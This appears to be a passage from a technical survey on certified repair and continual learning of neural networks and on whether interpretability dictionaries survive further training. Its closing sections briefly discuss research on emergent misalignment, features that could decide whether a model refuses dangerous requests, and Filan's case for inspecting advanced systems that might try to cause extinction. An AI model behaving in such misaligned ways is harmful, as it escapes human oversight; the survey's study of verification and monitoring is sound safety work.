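ProRepair also repaired all 36 collision-avoidance networks that broke a requirement about distant, slower aircraft, in 1 to 21 seconds each. APRNN, an earlier method that changes later layers, repaired eight of them. Ma and colleagues could not measure accuracy on these networks because the original training and test data are not public, so it is unclear how much the repairs changed the networks' advice in other situations. The proof covers only the requirements that the developer lists. To keep older guarantees, a developer would have to list them too, and the method would have to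 prove them again.

Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, follow a similar approach for decisions about people. They require the network to give the same decision to similar people who differ in a sensitive attribute such as gender. Their method, ProF, first trains the layers before the last one to narrow the interval bounds on their activations for each group of similar people. It then solves an optimisation problem for the last layer's weights, whose solution guarantees equal treatment within every group used for the repair. The proof covers only those groups. On the full data sets, the paper reports a fairness improvement of 95.93%, compared with 71.44% for the best earlier method.

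Neither method keeps the old network intact, so earlier proofs and explanations of its layers would need checking again. But the repairs apply to many inputs that the developer never examined, whereas REASSURE prevents useful changes elsewhere along with unwanted ones.

### Correcting outputs without learning

A patch requires a faulty input and a region in which the correct outputs are known. For an aircraft controller, a verifier can search for the faulty input, and its requirements specify which outputs are allowed. All the tests above used classifiers or controllers, whose requirements are much easier to write down than a language model's. REASSURE also depends on linear regions, which networks with smooth activation functions don't have.

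The number of linear regions can grow exponentially with the number of units, as can the number of cases in branch and bound. A fault that spans thousands of regions needs thousands of patches.

Patches are also a poor way to add an ability. The first stage of the XOR example computes OR as x₁ + x₂, with a cut-off of 0.5. All inputs between 0 and 1 lie in a single linear region, so the output there is still affine after an affine correction. For any affine function, the outputs on (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same sum as the outputs on (0, 1) and (1, 0). XOR requires the first two outputs to be below 0.5 and the other two to be at least 0.5, so the first sum would be less than 1 and the second at least 1. Therefore, no single patch for the whole region can turn OR into XOR.

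A smaller patch that subtracts 2 only where x₁ and x₂ are both at least 0.9 makes the network give the right answer on all four inputs. But the developer had to know the exception in advance and specify where it applies, so the network has learned nothing it could use on other inputs.

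## Can training be confined so that earlier guarantees survive?

A patch protects the rest of the network by staying inactive there, so it can't learn anything general. In continual learning, developers train one network on a series of tasks, and each round has to add something new without undoing what earlier checks proved. Ordinary training on only the new data often makes the network lose earlier abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

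Pham and Sun use the old proofs to guide training, then recheck them and try to repair any that no longer hold. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues calculate in advance how far each weight can safely move, and developers can then use any training method that stays within those limits.

### Steering training with old proofs

Pham and Sun start with a certificate for each requirement, and each certificate stores a range for every unit. Their one-way connections keep new units from affecting old ones, but training can still change the old weights and invalidate the certificates.

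To keep the old behaviour in the training data, they draw random inputs from the range that each requirement covers and label them with the old network's answers. They use at most ten inputs per certificate. These inputs differ from the original training data, and too many could change the network's behaviour unexpectedly.

Training then minimises

E + α Σ d² + β Σ (θ₀ − θ)²

where E is the error on all the training examples. In the α term, d is 0 for an activation inside its certified range. For an activation outside the range, d is the distance from the middle of the range. If the range is 0 to 2, for example, an activation of 3 adds (3 − 1)² = 4. The β term applies only to networks with new units, and it adds up how far the old weights θ have moved from their previous values θ₀. Both α and β were 0.001 in the experiments.

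The program computes the α penalty only for training inputs that a requirement covers. A new image will almost never lie within 0.01 per pixel of an old one, so for image classifiers nearly all of this penalty probably comes from the sampled inputs.

With the β penalty, the new units do most of the new learning. Pham and Sun prefer tuning the old units lightly to freezing them completely, but they didn't test a frozen version, so their results don't show how much the tuning helps. Freezing the old units would have required less checking, because their certified ranges would still have held.

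### Repairing a broken certificate

Penalties discourage violations but can't rule them out, so the program rechecks each certificate layer by layer. If a certificate fails, a verifier tries to prove the requirement again for the retrained network. If that also fails, the program tries to bring units back into their certified ranges by changing their biases, a step that Pham and Sun call clipping.

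Suppose a unit's certified range is 0 to 3, and its weighted inputs now sum to between 1 and 3.5. The bias must be at least 0 − 1 = −1 and at most 3 − 3.5 = −0.5. The program chooses the midpoint, −0.75, which puts the unit between 0.25 and 2.75. If the weighted inputs ranged from 1 to 5, no bias would work, because their range would be wider than the certified one.

This happened with one of the collision-avoidance networks, which no longer met the head-on requirement after retraining. No bias could keep the "clear of conflict" score within both its limits, because the lower limit required a bias of at least −0.1272 and the upper limit required one of at most −1.1367. The "weak right" score had the same problem, with a minimum bias of 1.3362 and a maximum of −0.0455.

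Pham and Sun resolved both conflicts by relaxing limits that the proof didn't need. The requirement holds as long as "weak right" scores higher than "clear of conflict", so raising "weak right" or lowering "clear of conflict" does no harm. They used a logic program to identify these two limits, then doubled them. The bias for "clear of conflict" could then lie anywhere from −3.4769 to −1.1367, and the bias for "weak right" from 1.3362 to 2.3407.

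The repaired network met the requirement, but its accuracy fell from 86.2% to 85.2%. A bias acts on every input, so a repair made for head-on encounters also shifts the scores in all other situations. When Pham and Sun relaxed the limits further, accuracy dropped sharply.

Their soundness theorem guarantees only that the certificates remaining after clipping are valid. If the program can't repair a certificate, it drops that certificate and undoes the changes to the biases, so a growth loop would have to treat a dropped certificate as a failed check.

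### What the proofs cost in accuracy

Pham and Sun tested the method on four kinds of network. They retrained 42 collision-avoidance networks on situations covered by a requirement whose conclusion is the opposite of the head-on requirement's. A digit network learned 0 to 4, then gained new units and learned 5 to 9. A network for CIFAR-10 photographs learned its ten classes in the same way. Each of these two networks had 25 requirements, each stating that the label of one test image must stay the same under tiny changes to its pixels. The last network predicted people's incomes and had ten requirements that the prediction must not depend on gender.

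The table gives the number of requirements that still held after retraining, followed by accuracy. In the last two columns, training also used 20% of the original data.

| Network | Plain retraining | Certified method | Plain, with old data | Certified, with old data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 37 of 42, 89.3% | 42 of 42, 89.4% | 42 of 42, 90.8% | 42 of 42, 90.7% |
| Digits | 0 of 25, 46.9% | 25 of 25, 74.7% | 23 of 25, 93.0% | 25 of 25, 93.2% |
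| Photographs | 0 of 25, 37.0% | 25 of 25, 33.0% | 4 of 25, 46.8% | 25 of 25, 39.8% |
| Income | 10 of 10, 81.9% | 10 of 10, 82.6% | 10 of 10, 84.1% | 10 of 10, 84.1% |

Plain retraining broke the requirement in five of the 42 collision-avoidance networks and all 50 of the image requirements, while the certified method preserved every requirement. The certified method's loss of accuracy was clearest on photographs, where it scored seven percentage points below plain retraining when some old data was available. Without old data, it scored four points below, but Pham and Sun found that the plainly retrained network had completely forgotten the first five classes.

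The sampled inputs accounted for most of the method's success. When the researchers added them to ordinary training, without the penalties or repairs, 41 of the 42 collision-avoidance networks and all 60 of the other requirements passed. Clipping was necessary for only one network. The whole method added only about half a minute to a training run of seven and a half minutes on photographs.

A longer test shows that a network can keep all its certificates and still forget much of what it learned. A digit network learned 0 and 1, then gained units and learned two more digits in each of four further rounds. All 25 certificates, which covered images of 0 and 1, survived every round. By the end, the network recognised 64.4% of the 0s, 78.1% of the 1s, and more than 95% of the 8s and 9s it had just learned. It recognised none of the digits from 2 to 7, because no certificate covered them and the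 last round of training included no images of them. Its overall accuracy was 34.2%, compared with 89.5% when training included 20% of the old data.

### A safe range for every weight

With Pham and Sun's method, developers learn only after training whether the guarantees survived. *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, 2022) provides a guarantee before the next round of training begins. The method gives each weight a range of values, and together the ranges form a box in the space of all possible weights.

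InterContiNet first trains the centre of a box, which sets a range for each weight, on a task. It then makes the box as large as the previous task's box allows, and shrinks it until enough training examples get the right label for every choice of weights inside. Each later box has to lie within the earlier ones, so later training can't leave the safe region. In one test on pictures of clothing, the network reached 95.3% accuracy on its first task. With a threshold of 95% of that accuracy, InterContiNet could guarantee that accuracy on the first task's training examples would never fall below about 90.5%.

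To check a box, the program computes interval bounds, but it keeps the input fixed and lets the weights vary. Consider a network with a single hidden unit, whose output is

y = v × ReLU(w × x)

with both weights equal to 1. Suppose the output must lie between 0.8 and 1.25 when x = 1. If w and v can each take any value from 0.9 to 1.1, the hidden unit's activation lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and the output lies between 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21. Every pair of weights in this box therefore meets the requirement.

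Wołczyk and colleagues trained InterContiNet on digits, two at a time, and then tested whether it could tell all ten apart. Its accuracy averaged 40.7%. They also tested two methods that provide no guarantee. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a common method that penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, averaged 18.9%. Learning without forgetting (LwF), which penalises changes in the network's outputs, reached 49.4%. A network trained on all ten digits at once reached 98.5%.

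Wołczyk and colleagues also warn that the box could shrink to nothing over a long series of tasks. They exclude batch normalisation because of its running averages.

### Finding a larger safe region

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call a safe region of this kind a locally invariant domain. It is a connected set T of weight settings that includes the current setting θ, and every setting θ′ in it meets the same limit:

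average of φ(θ′, x, y) ≤ δ for every θ′ in T

φ measures the network's error on an input x with correct answer y. In the experiments, φ is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so δ = 0.1 means accuracy on the earlier task can't fall below 90%.

The smallest such domain contains only the current weights, which is strict freezing. It is safe whenever the current network meets the limit, but training can't change anything. Developers need a larger domain, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues look for the largest one they can prove safe. InterContiNet looks only for a box that meets its threshold.

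Searching every possible shape would be intractable, so their algorithm uses boxes. It tries to maximise

size of T + λ (δ − φ̄)

where φ̄ is an upper limit on the average of φ anywhere in the box, computed with interval bounds. The program increases λ while φ̄ is above δ, which makes violations more costly, and reduces it when there is room to spare. Since accuracy changes in jumps, the program uses the average probability of the right label during this search. It then computes the guaranteed minimum accuracy of the finished box.

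Once the box is ready, developers can train on any new data with any method, and a projection step moves the weights back into the box whenever they leave it. In the example above, suppose training changes the weights to w = 1.4 and v = 0.95, which would give an output of 1.33 and break the requirement. The projection step moves w back to 1.1, the nearest allowed value, and the output becomes 1.045.

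Projection can also undo harmless changes. With w = 0.8 and v = 1.25, the network computes exactly what it did before, but both weights are outside the box. A box gives each weight its own limits, so it can't allow a smaller w only when v is larger. The framework also allows tilted shapes called zonotopes, which can represent some links between weights.

After several tasks, the weights have to stay in the intersection of all the boxes. If the first task allows a weight between 0.9 and 1.1 and the second allows it between 1.05 and 1.3, later training can only move it between 1.05 and 1.1. Without new checks on old data, each added task either shrinks the intersection or leaves it unchanged.

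### A large box can leave little room to learn

A box can be large in directions that don't help with the next task. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that the boxes most useful for a second task appeared early in the search. The boxes kept growing after that, probably because the program widened the ranges of unimportant weights while holding the decisive ones almost fixed. The researchers therefore save several boxes during the search and let training use either the nearest one or the one with the lowest error on new examples.

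In deep networks, interval bounds also become looser with every layer. Suppose a first-layer unit's activation can vary from 1 − r to 1 + r, depending on one weight, and 100 units in the next layer copy it. The output adds 50 of these copies and subtracts the other 50, so it is always 0. Interval bounds treat the copies as independent and give a range from −100r to 100r. If the output has to stay within 0.5 of zero, the program can allow an r of only 0.005, whereas a last-layer weight that multiplies an activation of 1 could move by 0.5 on its own.

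Early weights therefore tend to get very narrow ranges. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that in a sufficiently deep network the early layers can become effectively frozen, while the final layers remain fairly free to change. The early layers freeze because the bounds are weak, and larger changes to their weights might still be safe.

*InTAct* (2025) tries to avoid this looseness by constraining activations instead of weights. It records the range of activations on earlier tasks and aims to keep each layer's output the same for any activations within that range. Because this guarantee applies layer by layer, bounds don't have to be propagated through the whole network. The guarantee holds only while activations stay within the recorded ranges.

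Developers can make better use of the limited room for changing weights if they know something about the next task. In a test on digits, a network confined to an ordinary box averaged 20% accuracy on its second task. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues then used a few examples of that task to identify the weights it would need, and froze the other 82.5%. Accuracy rose to 73%, although it varied widely between runs. Without such examples, the best result was 39%. Freezing most of the weights helped because the program could then allow larger changes to the rest.

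### Tests on images and text

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained and certified a small network on digits, using two convolutional layers and one ordinary layer. It distinguished all the digits it had learned so far about as well as networks trained with EWC or LwF, and it also had a guaranteed minimum accuracy. InterContiNet's boxes often collapsed. Learning two tasks took 43 seconds with their method, 70 seconds with InterContiNet and 16 seconds with ordinary training.

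The photograph test used ResNet-18, a much deeper network, but after the first task the researchers froze everything except the last layer. The test therefore doesn't show that the method works when a whole deep network has to learn. In one version, the network had to keep identifying whether a picture showed an animal, even as new kinds of animals and vehicles appeared. It was more accurate than the networks trained with the standard methods, but its guaranteed minimum accuracy was lower than the accuracy those networks achieved.

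The researchers also tested text classifiers. They used frozen language models to turn each text into a list of numbers, and trained a single layer on those numbers to detect hate speech. They then certified a box for that layer and retrained it on five other collections of hate speech. The guarantees were high enough to be useful, though accuracy on the new collection was sometimes slightly lower. Tests on the sentiment of messages in several languages gave similar results. As with the sentence classifiers in the verifier contest, the certificates don't cover the language models themselves.

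Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest that a model's publisher could one day let customers train it as long as its weights stay within a certified box. The guarantee would hold even if a customer chose harmful training data, because it depends only on where the weights end up. But the publisher would need a way to enforce that limit and a precise requirement that captures the behaviour it wants to preserve.

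Guarantees for language models themselves are weaker. *CRAFT* (2026) merges what a model learns from each new task into a component that several tasks share. It proves a limit on forgetting that depends on how much the model's outputs change on an old task's prompts, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence of 0.02 means the probability of any outcome has changed by at most √(0.02/2) = 0.1. *CRAFT* does not prove that its training penalty keeps the divergence small, so developers have to measure it on the old prompts.

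### Keeping an agent's actions safe

*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies safe boxes to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards which action to take in each state. An action is unsafe if it could lead directly to an unsafe state, such as a hole in the ice. The network meets the safety requirement if its highest-scoring action is safe in every state where at least one action is unsafe.

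Constructing the box requires a smooth measure of safety, so the program adds up the probabilities the network gives to the safe actions. If k actions are safe, their total must exceed k/(k + 1), which guarantees that the most likely action is safe. With two safe actions, for example, the total must exceed ⅔, so at least one of them has a probability above ⅓, and all the unsafe actions together have less than ⅓.

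This test is stricter than necessary. Suppose only one of five actions is safe, and it has a probability of 0.25 while each of the others has 0.1875. The network would choose the safe action, but it would fail the test because the total probability of safe actions is below ½.

The theorem guarantees that every network in the box chooses safe actions on the old task, under four conditions:

- There are finitely many states and actions, and the developer can identify every unsafe action.
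- Every state with an unsafe action also has a safe one.
- The network passes the test above before the new training begins.
- In use, the network always takes its highest-scoring action.

The last condition matters because a network that samples actions according to their probabilities could still pick an unsafe one. The theorem also doesn't cover hazards that appear only in the new task.

Anisimov and colleagues tested the method in two small grid worlds. In Frozen Lake, the agent has to reach a goal without falling through holes. In Poisoned Apple, it has to collect safe apples and avoid poisoned ones. The positions of the holes and apples differ between the old task and the new one. The networks had two hidden layers of 64 or 256 units. Before adaptation, the researchers trained them further until they chose safe actions in every state of the old task where an unsafe action was possible.

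The table gives averages over ten runs. "Safe states" is the share of states where the network chose a safe action, counting only states that also have an unsafe one.

| World and training method | Safe states, old task | Safe episodes, old task | Reward, old task | Reward, new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake 4 × 4, unrestricted | 88% | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake 4 × 4, EWC | 94% | 60% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
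| Frozen Lake 4 × 4, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple 5 × 5, unrestricted | 93% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Poisoned Apple 5 × 5, EWC | 93% | 100% | 1.02 | 0.86 |
| Poisoned Apple 5 × 5, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |

Unrestricted training in Frozen Lake left the network safe in 88% of states but in only 10% of episodes, because one bad choice on the usual route is enough to end an episode in a hole. In Poisoned Apple, every method produced only safe episodes, but unrestricted training and EWC left unsafe choices in states that the agent didn't visit, so sampled runs would have missed them.

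SafeAdapt preserved safety but did not always preserve performance. In Poisoned Apple, the reward on the old task fell from 1.96 to 0.91, the same as after unrestricted training. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the box contains a network that can complete either task. On a larger, 8 × 8 Frozen Lake, the network stayed safe on the old task but earned an average reward of 0.88 on the new one, compared with 1.00 after unrestricted training.

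A new hazard requires a different kind of repair because it changes the requirement itself. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) handles this case with barrier certificates, functions that separate the states a system can reach from the unsafe ones. It divides the states into a region the change doesn't affect and a region around the new hazard. Only the second region gets a new certificate, and the controller changes only if necessary. The proof must also cover every step that crosses between the regions.

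### How the guarantees differ

These methods protect different things, so a developer could pass one kind of check and fail another.

| | Pham and Sun | Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues | Anisimov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they guarantee | Each requirement whose certificate survives | A minimum accuracy on earlier tasks | A safe choice of action |
| For which inputs | Every input in the stated ranges | A sample of inputs, with a statistical argument for others | Every state of the old task with an unsafe action |
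| When the guarantee is known | After training and repair | Before training | Before training |
| Room to learn | Old and new weights can move freely, but certificates may be lost | Weights can move only within the box | Weights can move only within the box |
| Tested with new units | Yes | No | No |

A minimum accuracy is a weak safety requirement because a network with 95% accuracy could make all its mistakes in the most dangerous situations. A developer could choose a stricter φ, but the program would still evaluate it only on sampled inputs. Pham and Sun's certificates cover whole ranges of inputs, but only where someone has written a requirement. Anisimov and colleagues can cover every relevant state because their worlds are small enough to list all the states.

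How much a network can still learn under a guarantee is harder to compare, because the tests had little in common. SafeAdapt did not reduce performance on the new task in the two smallest worlds, where many different networks could presumably meet the safety requirement. The digit network with an ordinary box learned little of its second task. So the amount a network can still learn seems to depend heavily on how much the old and new tasks conflict, as well as on the method.

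### Room for new components

Neither Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues nor Anisimov and colleagues added units to a network. A box for the old weights doesn't limit weights added later, so a growing network would need a new box. The developer could add the new component with outgoing weights of zero, so that the requirement still holds, and then calculate safe ranges for all the weights. This calculation would require examples from the old task, whereas a certificate like Pham and Sun's already includes a description of the inputs it covers.

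The old weights and the new component would have to share one margin. In the one-unit example, the output must stay between 0.8 and 1.25 when x = 1. If w and v can each vary from 0.9 to 1.1, the old part's output ranges from 0.81 to 1.21. A new component could then lower the output by at most 0.01 or raise it by at most 0.04.

If the developer freezes w and v at 1, the old part's output is exactly 1. The new component can then lower it by up to 0.2 or raise it by up to 0.25. If a new unit's activation is 2 on this input, its outgoing weight can be between −0.1 and 0.125. If the old weights were free to move within their box, the outgoing weight would have to stay between −0.005 and 0.02.

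Freezing therefore makes sense when new components will do most of the learning, because it leaves them the whole margin. If the old features are out of date, as Pham and Sun fear, the developer could use some of the margin to tune them, but that would leave less for each later component.

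## Does a frozen component keep its meaning as the network grows?

A network can pass every check on its outputs while people's explanations of its parts go out of date. Whether a frozen component keeps its meaning depends on three things:

- whether it responds to the same inputs as before;
- whether it has the same effect on the network's output;
- whether the explanation holds for inputs that the network meets only after it has grown.

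Freezing a component keeps its responses the same only if nothing new feeds into it. Even then, freezing doesn't show that people described those responses correctly. Researchers usually base an explanation on the inputs they have examined, so they can rely on it only for those inputs.

The XOR network shows how the other two can fail. The frozen unit h₁ alone determined the output after the first stage, but its effect changed after the second stage because h₂ could override it. A unit's description can also fail on new inputs. "Active when both inputs are on" correctly describes h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) for all four combinations of 0 and 1. But if a later stage allows an input of 2, the description is false even though the unit hasn't changed, because h₂ outputs 1 on (2, 0), just as it does on (1, 1).

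### Responses that the first explanation missed

Under superposition, a unit that seems to detect one feature often responds weakly to others. Suppose a frozen unit computes

u = P + 0.1Q

where P and Q are each 1 if a feature is present and 0 if it is absent. Researchers who look at the inputs with the highest activations will see P every time and call u a P detector. The original network may have no use for the small response to Q.

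Now suppose a later unit v receives u and also a separate signal p that equals P. Training could give it the weights 10 and −10:

v = ReLU(10u − 10p) = Q

The later unit detects Q perfectly, and the frozen unit is its only source of information about Q. Removing the "P detector" to stop the network from using P would also stop it from recognising Q.

A whole layer can gain usable features in the same way. In the earlier example, two units hold three features, A, B and C. When only A is active, the reading along B's arrow is −½, which a ReLU sets to 0. A later unit that reads in the direction opposite to B's arrow gets ½ when only A or only C is active, and 0 after the ReLU when only B is. It therefore detects "A or C", which is not one of the original three features.

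This kind of surprise is easier to control if the explanation includes a limit on the size of the unexplained part. In the example with u, the part not due to P is at most 0.1. With an outgoing weight of 10, it can change the next unit's sum by up to 1, but if the developer keeps the weight at or below 0.5, it can change the sum by at most 0.05. Researchers would need to prove the limit of 0.1 for every relevant input, since a small error on the inputs they examined is little evidence of a small error on the others.

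### Pictures of every unit

The oldest evidence on frozen units comes from cascade-correlation. A longer, 1991 version of Fahlman and Lebiere's paper plots the response of each unit in a two-spirals network. The network has only two inputs, so a flat picture can show a unit's activation across the whole input range, including between the training examples. Each unit's plot appears next to a plot of the network's output just before that unit was added.

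The first six units follow the inner one and a half turns of the spirals smoothly, and each builds on the earlier ones to reach further around the centre. Later units break this pattern and, in Fahlman and Lebiere's words, "opportunistically grab chunks of the remaining error", although some still curve around the centre.

This is probably a general problem with growing a network by correcting its errors. Early units learn the large, regular part of the task, which is often easy to describe. Later units learn whatever the earlier ones got wrong, so a description of them makes sense only alongside a description of those mistakes. The example may also make the units look tidier than usual, because the network in the pictures has 12 hidden units, and only four of 100 runs in the main test produced a network that small.

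Each picture of a frozen unit stays correct as the network grows, because nothing new feeds into the unit. But the picture doesn't show how the unit affects the output, which also depends on the output weights. Fahlman and Lebiere write that training on new examples may alter these weights, but that they are quickly restored if the network returns to the original problem.

The method also works only for networks with very few inputs. A grid with 100 values per input has 10,000 points for two inputs and 10 billion for the five inputs of a collision-avoidance network. For images or text, researchers have to choose examples, and they may choose the wrong ones.

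### How new columns use old features

Rusu and colleagues measured how much each new column in a progressive network relied on the frozen ones. In their slower method, they added random noise to one layer of one column and increased it until the game score fell by half. The more important the layer, the less noise this takes. They defined the layer's importance as 1/σ², where σ² is the variance of the noise at that point, and divided it by the total over all columns to get the layer's share. For example, if the game score halves at a variance of 1 in the old column and 4 in the new one, their importances are 1 and ¼, so the old column's share is 80% and the new one's is 20%.

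This was too slow to use widely, so they mostly used a measure based on the Fisher information. They calculated how much a tiny change in an activation would change the logarithm of the probability of the chosen action, squared this sensitivity, averaged it over the situations that arise in the game, and again computed each column's share. For instance, sensitivities of 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.09 and 0.01 when squared, giving shares of 90% and 10%. They compared the two methods on Pong and found very similar results.

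The first layer of the Pong network had eight filters but effectively used only one. Networks that learned a second version of the game reused that filter. It was enough to detect both the ball's motion and the paddle's position, so describing it as a "ball detector" would have been incomplete from the start.

What the new column reused depended on how the game had changed:

- When the new game was a mirror image, the network reused both layers of visual features but had to relearn most of the next layer, which turns positions and speeds into actions.
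- When the new game was zoomed, it reused the simplest visual features and learned new ones at the next level.
- When the new game had visual noise, it learned some new features even at the lowest level. In the opposite direction, from noisy to ordinary Pong, all the visual features carried over.

In the mirrored game, the frozen filter responds to a paddle as before, but the player's own paddle is now on the other side of the screen, so the same response calls for a different action. The noisy game shows how an explanation can fail on new inputs. Rusu and colleagues think the filter learned on clean images was probably not tolerant enough of noise. If so, "detects the ball" would be true in the game the researchers had examined but unreliable in the noisy one, even though the filter computes the same function in both.

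Each column has its own outputs, so a frozen filter keeps its old effect and gains another for each new column. An explanation of what the filter does should therefore state which output it refers to.

Rusu and colleagues also found that networks trained on Atari games relied mostly on a shrinking share of their old features as they grew. Networks with two, three and four columns had 12, 24 and 36 old filters available in the second layer. Researchers may therefore need to examine only a few old features to explain each new column. They still need their notes on the rest, because a later column could start using a feature that earlier ones ignored.

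These measurements show which features a network depends on, but not what those features represent. The Fisher measure is also local, so it can miss a feature that has no effect when it changes slightly but a large effect when it disappears. And the averages cover only the situations the trained network encounters, so a feature that matters in a rare emergency could look unimportant.

### Do explanations of a language model survive tuning?

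A large language model has far too many units to draw, and superposition may mix their functions. Researchers therefore often use a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few items from a long list. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) gives a standard version. For a list of activations x, it computes

f = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ), then x̂ = W_d f + b_d

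Here f contains the strength of each item, and x̂ is an attempt to rebuild x from them. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

where dᵢ is the direction that item i adds to the activations. The first term rewards accurate rebuilding, and the second rewards using few items. Researchers then label the items by looking at texts that activate them. The result works like a dictionary for the layer, and a practical question is whether the dictionary still works after further training.

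Most of the evidence comes from chat tuning, in which developers train a text-predicting base model to follow instructions. This tuning usually changes weights throughout the model, so the evidence about frozen parts is only indirect.

*Gemma Scope* (2024), a collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, compares autoencoders trained on a base model with those trained on its chat version. The researchers tested both sets on 1,024 responses that the 9-billion-weight chat model wrote to prompts from tuning data. When they replaced the chat model's activations with reconstructions, the base autoencoders increased its prediction error almost as little as the chat autoencoders did. They suggest that tuning mostly changes how strongly the model uses existing features, and adds some chat-specific ones that have less influence on the next token.

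*Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) gives figures for a smaller model with about 2 billion weights. On 409,000 tokens of web text, replacing activations with the base dictionary's reconstructions raised the error by 0.8631 in the base model and 0.8860 in the chat model. The paper concludes that the dictionary transfers between the two.

The difference of 0.0229 is small, but both increases are large. If the error is measured in natural logarithms, as is usual, an increase of 0.8631 multiplies perplexity by about 2.4. The dictionary therefore omits a lot of what even the base model uses, and two models can score nearly the same while relying on different parts of what it omits. The test also used web text, which is unlikely to elicit chat behavior from a chat model.

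A dictionary can have a low average error and still miss the features that matter most for safety. If a new feature affects one token in 10,000, and leaving it out raises the error on that token by 5, the average error rises by only 0.0005, about a fiftieth of the difference between the two Gemma models. The dictionary would look almost perfect without the feature, even if that feature determined whether the model refused a dangerous request.

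The test checks whether the old items can still be combined to rebuild the activations well enough for the model to work, so a good score also doesn't confirm the labels. An item labelled "formal letters" could respond to something broader in the chat model without affecting the score. To check the labels, researchers have to look again at what activates each item, and strengthen or weaken the item to see how the output changes.

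*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) relies on such a transfer. It trains a dictionary of about 2.1 million items, with 64 active for each token, on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, then uses it to analyse chat conversations with later versions of the model. Using the same items for every version makes comparison easy. But if further training creates a feature that the base model lacked, the dictionary has no item for it, and the feature will show up as reconstruction error or as a misleading mixture of old items.

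### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder avoids part of this problem by learning a single dictionary from both models at once. In the version defined in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025), the strength of item j on a text depends on the activations h of both models:

fⱼ = ReLU( eⱼ · h_base + e′ⱼ · h_chat + bⱼ )

Each item has one direction, dⱼ, for rebuilding the base model's activations and another, d′ⱼ, for rebuilding the chat model's. If the directions have similar lengths, both models use the feature. If dⱼ is close to zero, the feature appears to be new in the chat model, and if d′ⱼ is close to zero, it appears to have vanished from it.

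These appearances can be wrong. Training also minimises a penalty of μ Σⱼ fⱼ(‖dⱼ‖ + ‖d′ⱼ‖), which can push a weak feature all the way to zero. Suppose a feature has a strength of 0.6 in the base model and 0.4 in the chat model. In a simplified crosscoder with one item and squared errors, training minimises

½(0.6 − z)² + ½(0.4 − z′)² + μ(z + z′)

where z and z′ are the strengths it assigns, neither of which can be negative. With μ = 0.5, the best choice is z = 0.1 and z′ = 0. The crosscoder would report that the feature disappeared during tuning, although it only became a third weaker.

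The method also works with more than two versions of a model. *Crosscoding Through Time* uses crosscoders to track how linguistic features emerge and settle during pretraining. All the weights change during pretraining, but the same approach would suit a network grown in stages, with a snapshot taken after each stage.

### Following a frozen layer through several stages

None of these language-model studies freezes a component, explains it, and rechecks the explanation after each of several growth stages. Their results for changed weights make it plausible that explanations of what a frozen component responds to often survive, since a frozen layer's responses should change less than a retrained layer's. The results are weaker evidence about explanations of the component's effect on the output, because all new learning has to happen outside the frozen parts, and new parts may use the old features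 in ways that ordinary tuning would not.

If nothing new feeds into the frozen layer, it gives exactly the same activations on the old texts after the network grows. A dictionary for that layer will rebuild them exactly as well as before, and a crosscoder that compares the layer before and after growth will find no difference. Both results are certain in advance, so a study of this kind can't count them as evidence that the explanation still holds.

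The rise in prediction error would be more informative. Suppose that replacing the frozen layer's activations with rebuilt ones raises the error on a set of old texts by 0.2 after stage one and by 0.5 after stage three. The original and rebuilt activations are the same at both stages, so the larger rise must come from later parts of the network, which now depend more on something the dictionary leaves out, such as the weak response to Q in the earlier example. If the rise stayed at 0.2, that would be reassuring but not conclusive, because changes in different directions could cancel out.

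The researchers would also have to repeat experiments on individual features after each stage, such as raising the "blue" feature by a fixed amount to see whether it still pushes the output towards blue-related topics. And they would have to test the labels on text new to the network, such as code or legal documents introduced in a new stage.

Frozen models with adapters allow an especially clean comparison, because the developer can run the same text with and without the adapter. Any difference in a frozen layer's activations or effect then comes from the adapter.

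### Does understanding the parts explain the whole?

If every part of a network had an explanation that stayed correct as the network grew, people could follow what the network does on any single input by working through the parts in order, but they might still not know everything it could do.

Understanding every part of a network is not enough to support a safety claim about all inputs. In the networks built from 3-SAT problems in the verifier contest, anyone can fully understand each unit in a minute, but in the hardest cases no known method can quickly determine whether some input violates the network's requirement.

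In *An Analytic Perspective on AI Alignment*, Daniel Filan argues for understanding networks from the inside. He expects that training won't provide enough assurance about advanced AI systems, because developers can't simulate all the situations a system will face. The system's own actions may change what it encounters, and other people may learn to exploit it. He therefore wants developers to be able to tell, before they use a system, whether it could cause human extinction and whether it might try.

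Filan says the method of inspection should not rely on machine learning unless people have already understood and verified the system that does the inspecting. A sparse autoencoder is itself a trained network, so a developer who followed this rule would have to verify the autoencoder's dictionary before trusting it.

He also considers an alternative close to staged growth, in which developers start with simple systems, watch how they behave, and stop to fix problems as they scale up. He rejects it as a substitute for inspection because developers will at some point use a system of a given power for the first time, and its problems may be much worse than those of the system before it. This objection counts against relying on behavioural tests at each stage, but less against a growth loop that also explains each new part, provided the explanations would reveal the danger.

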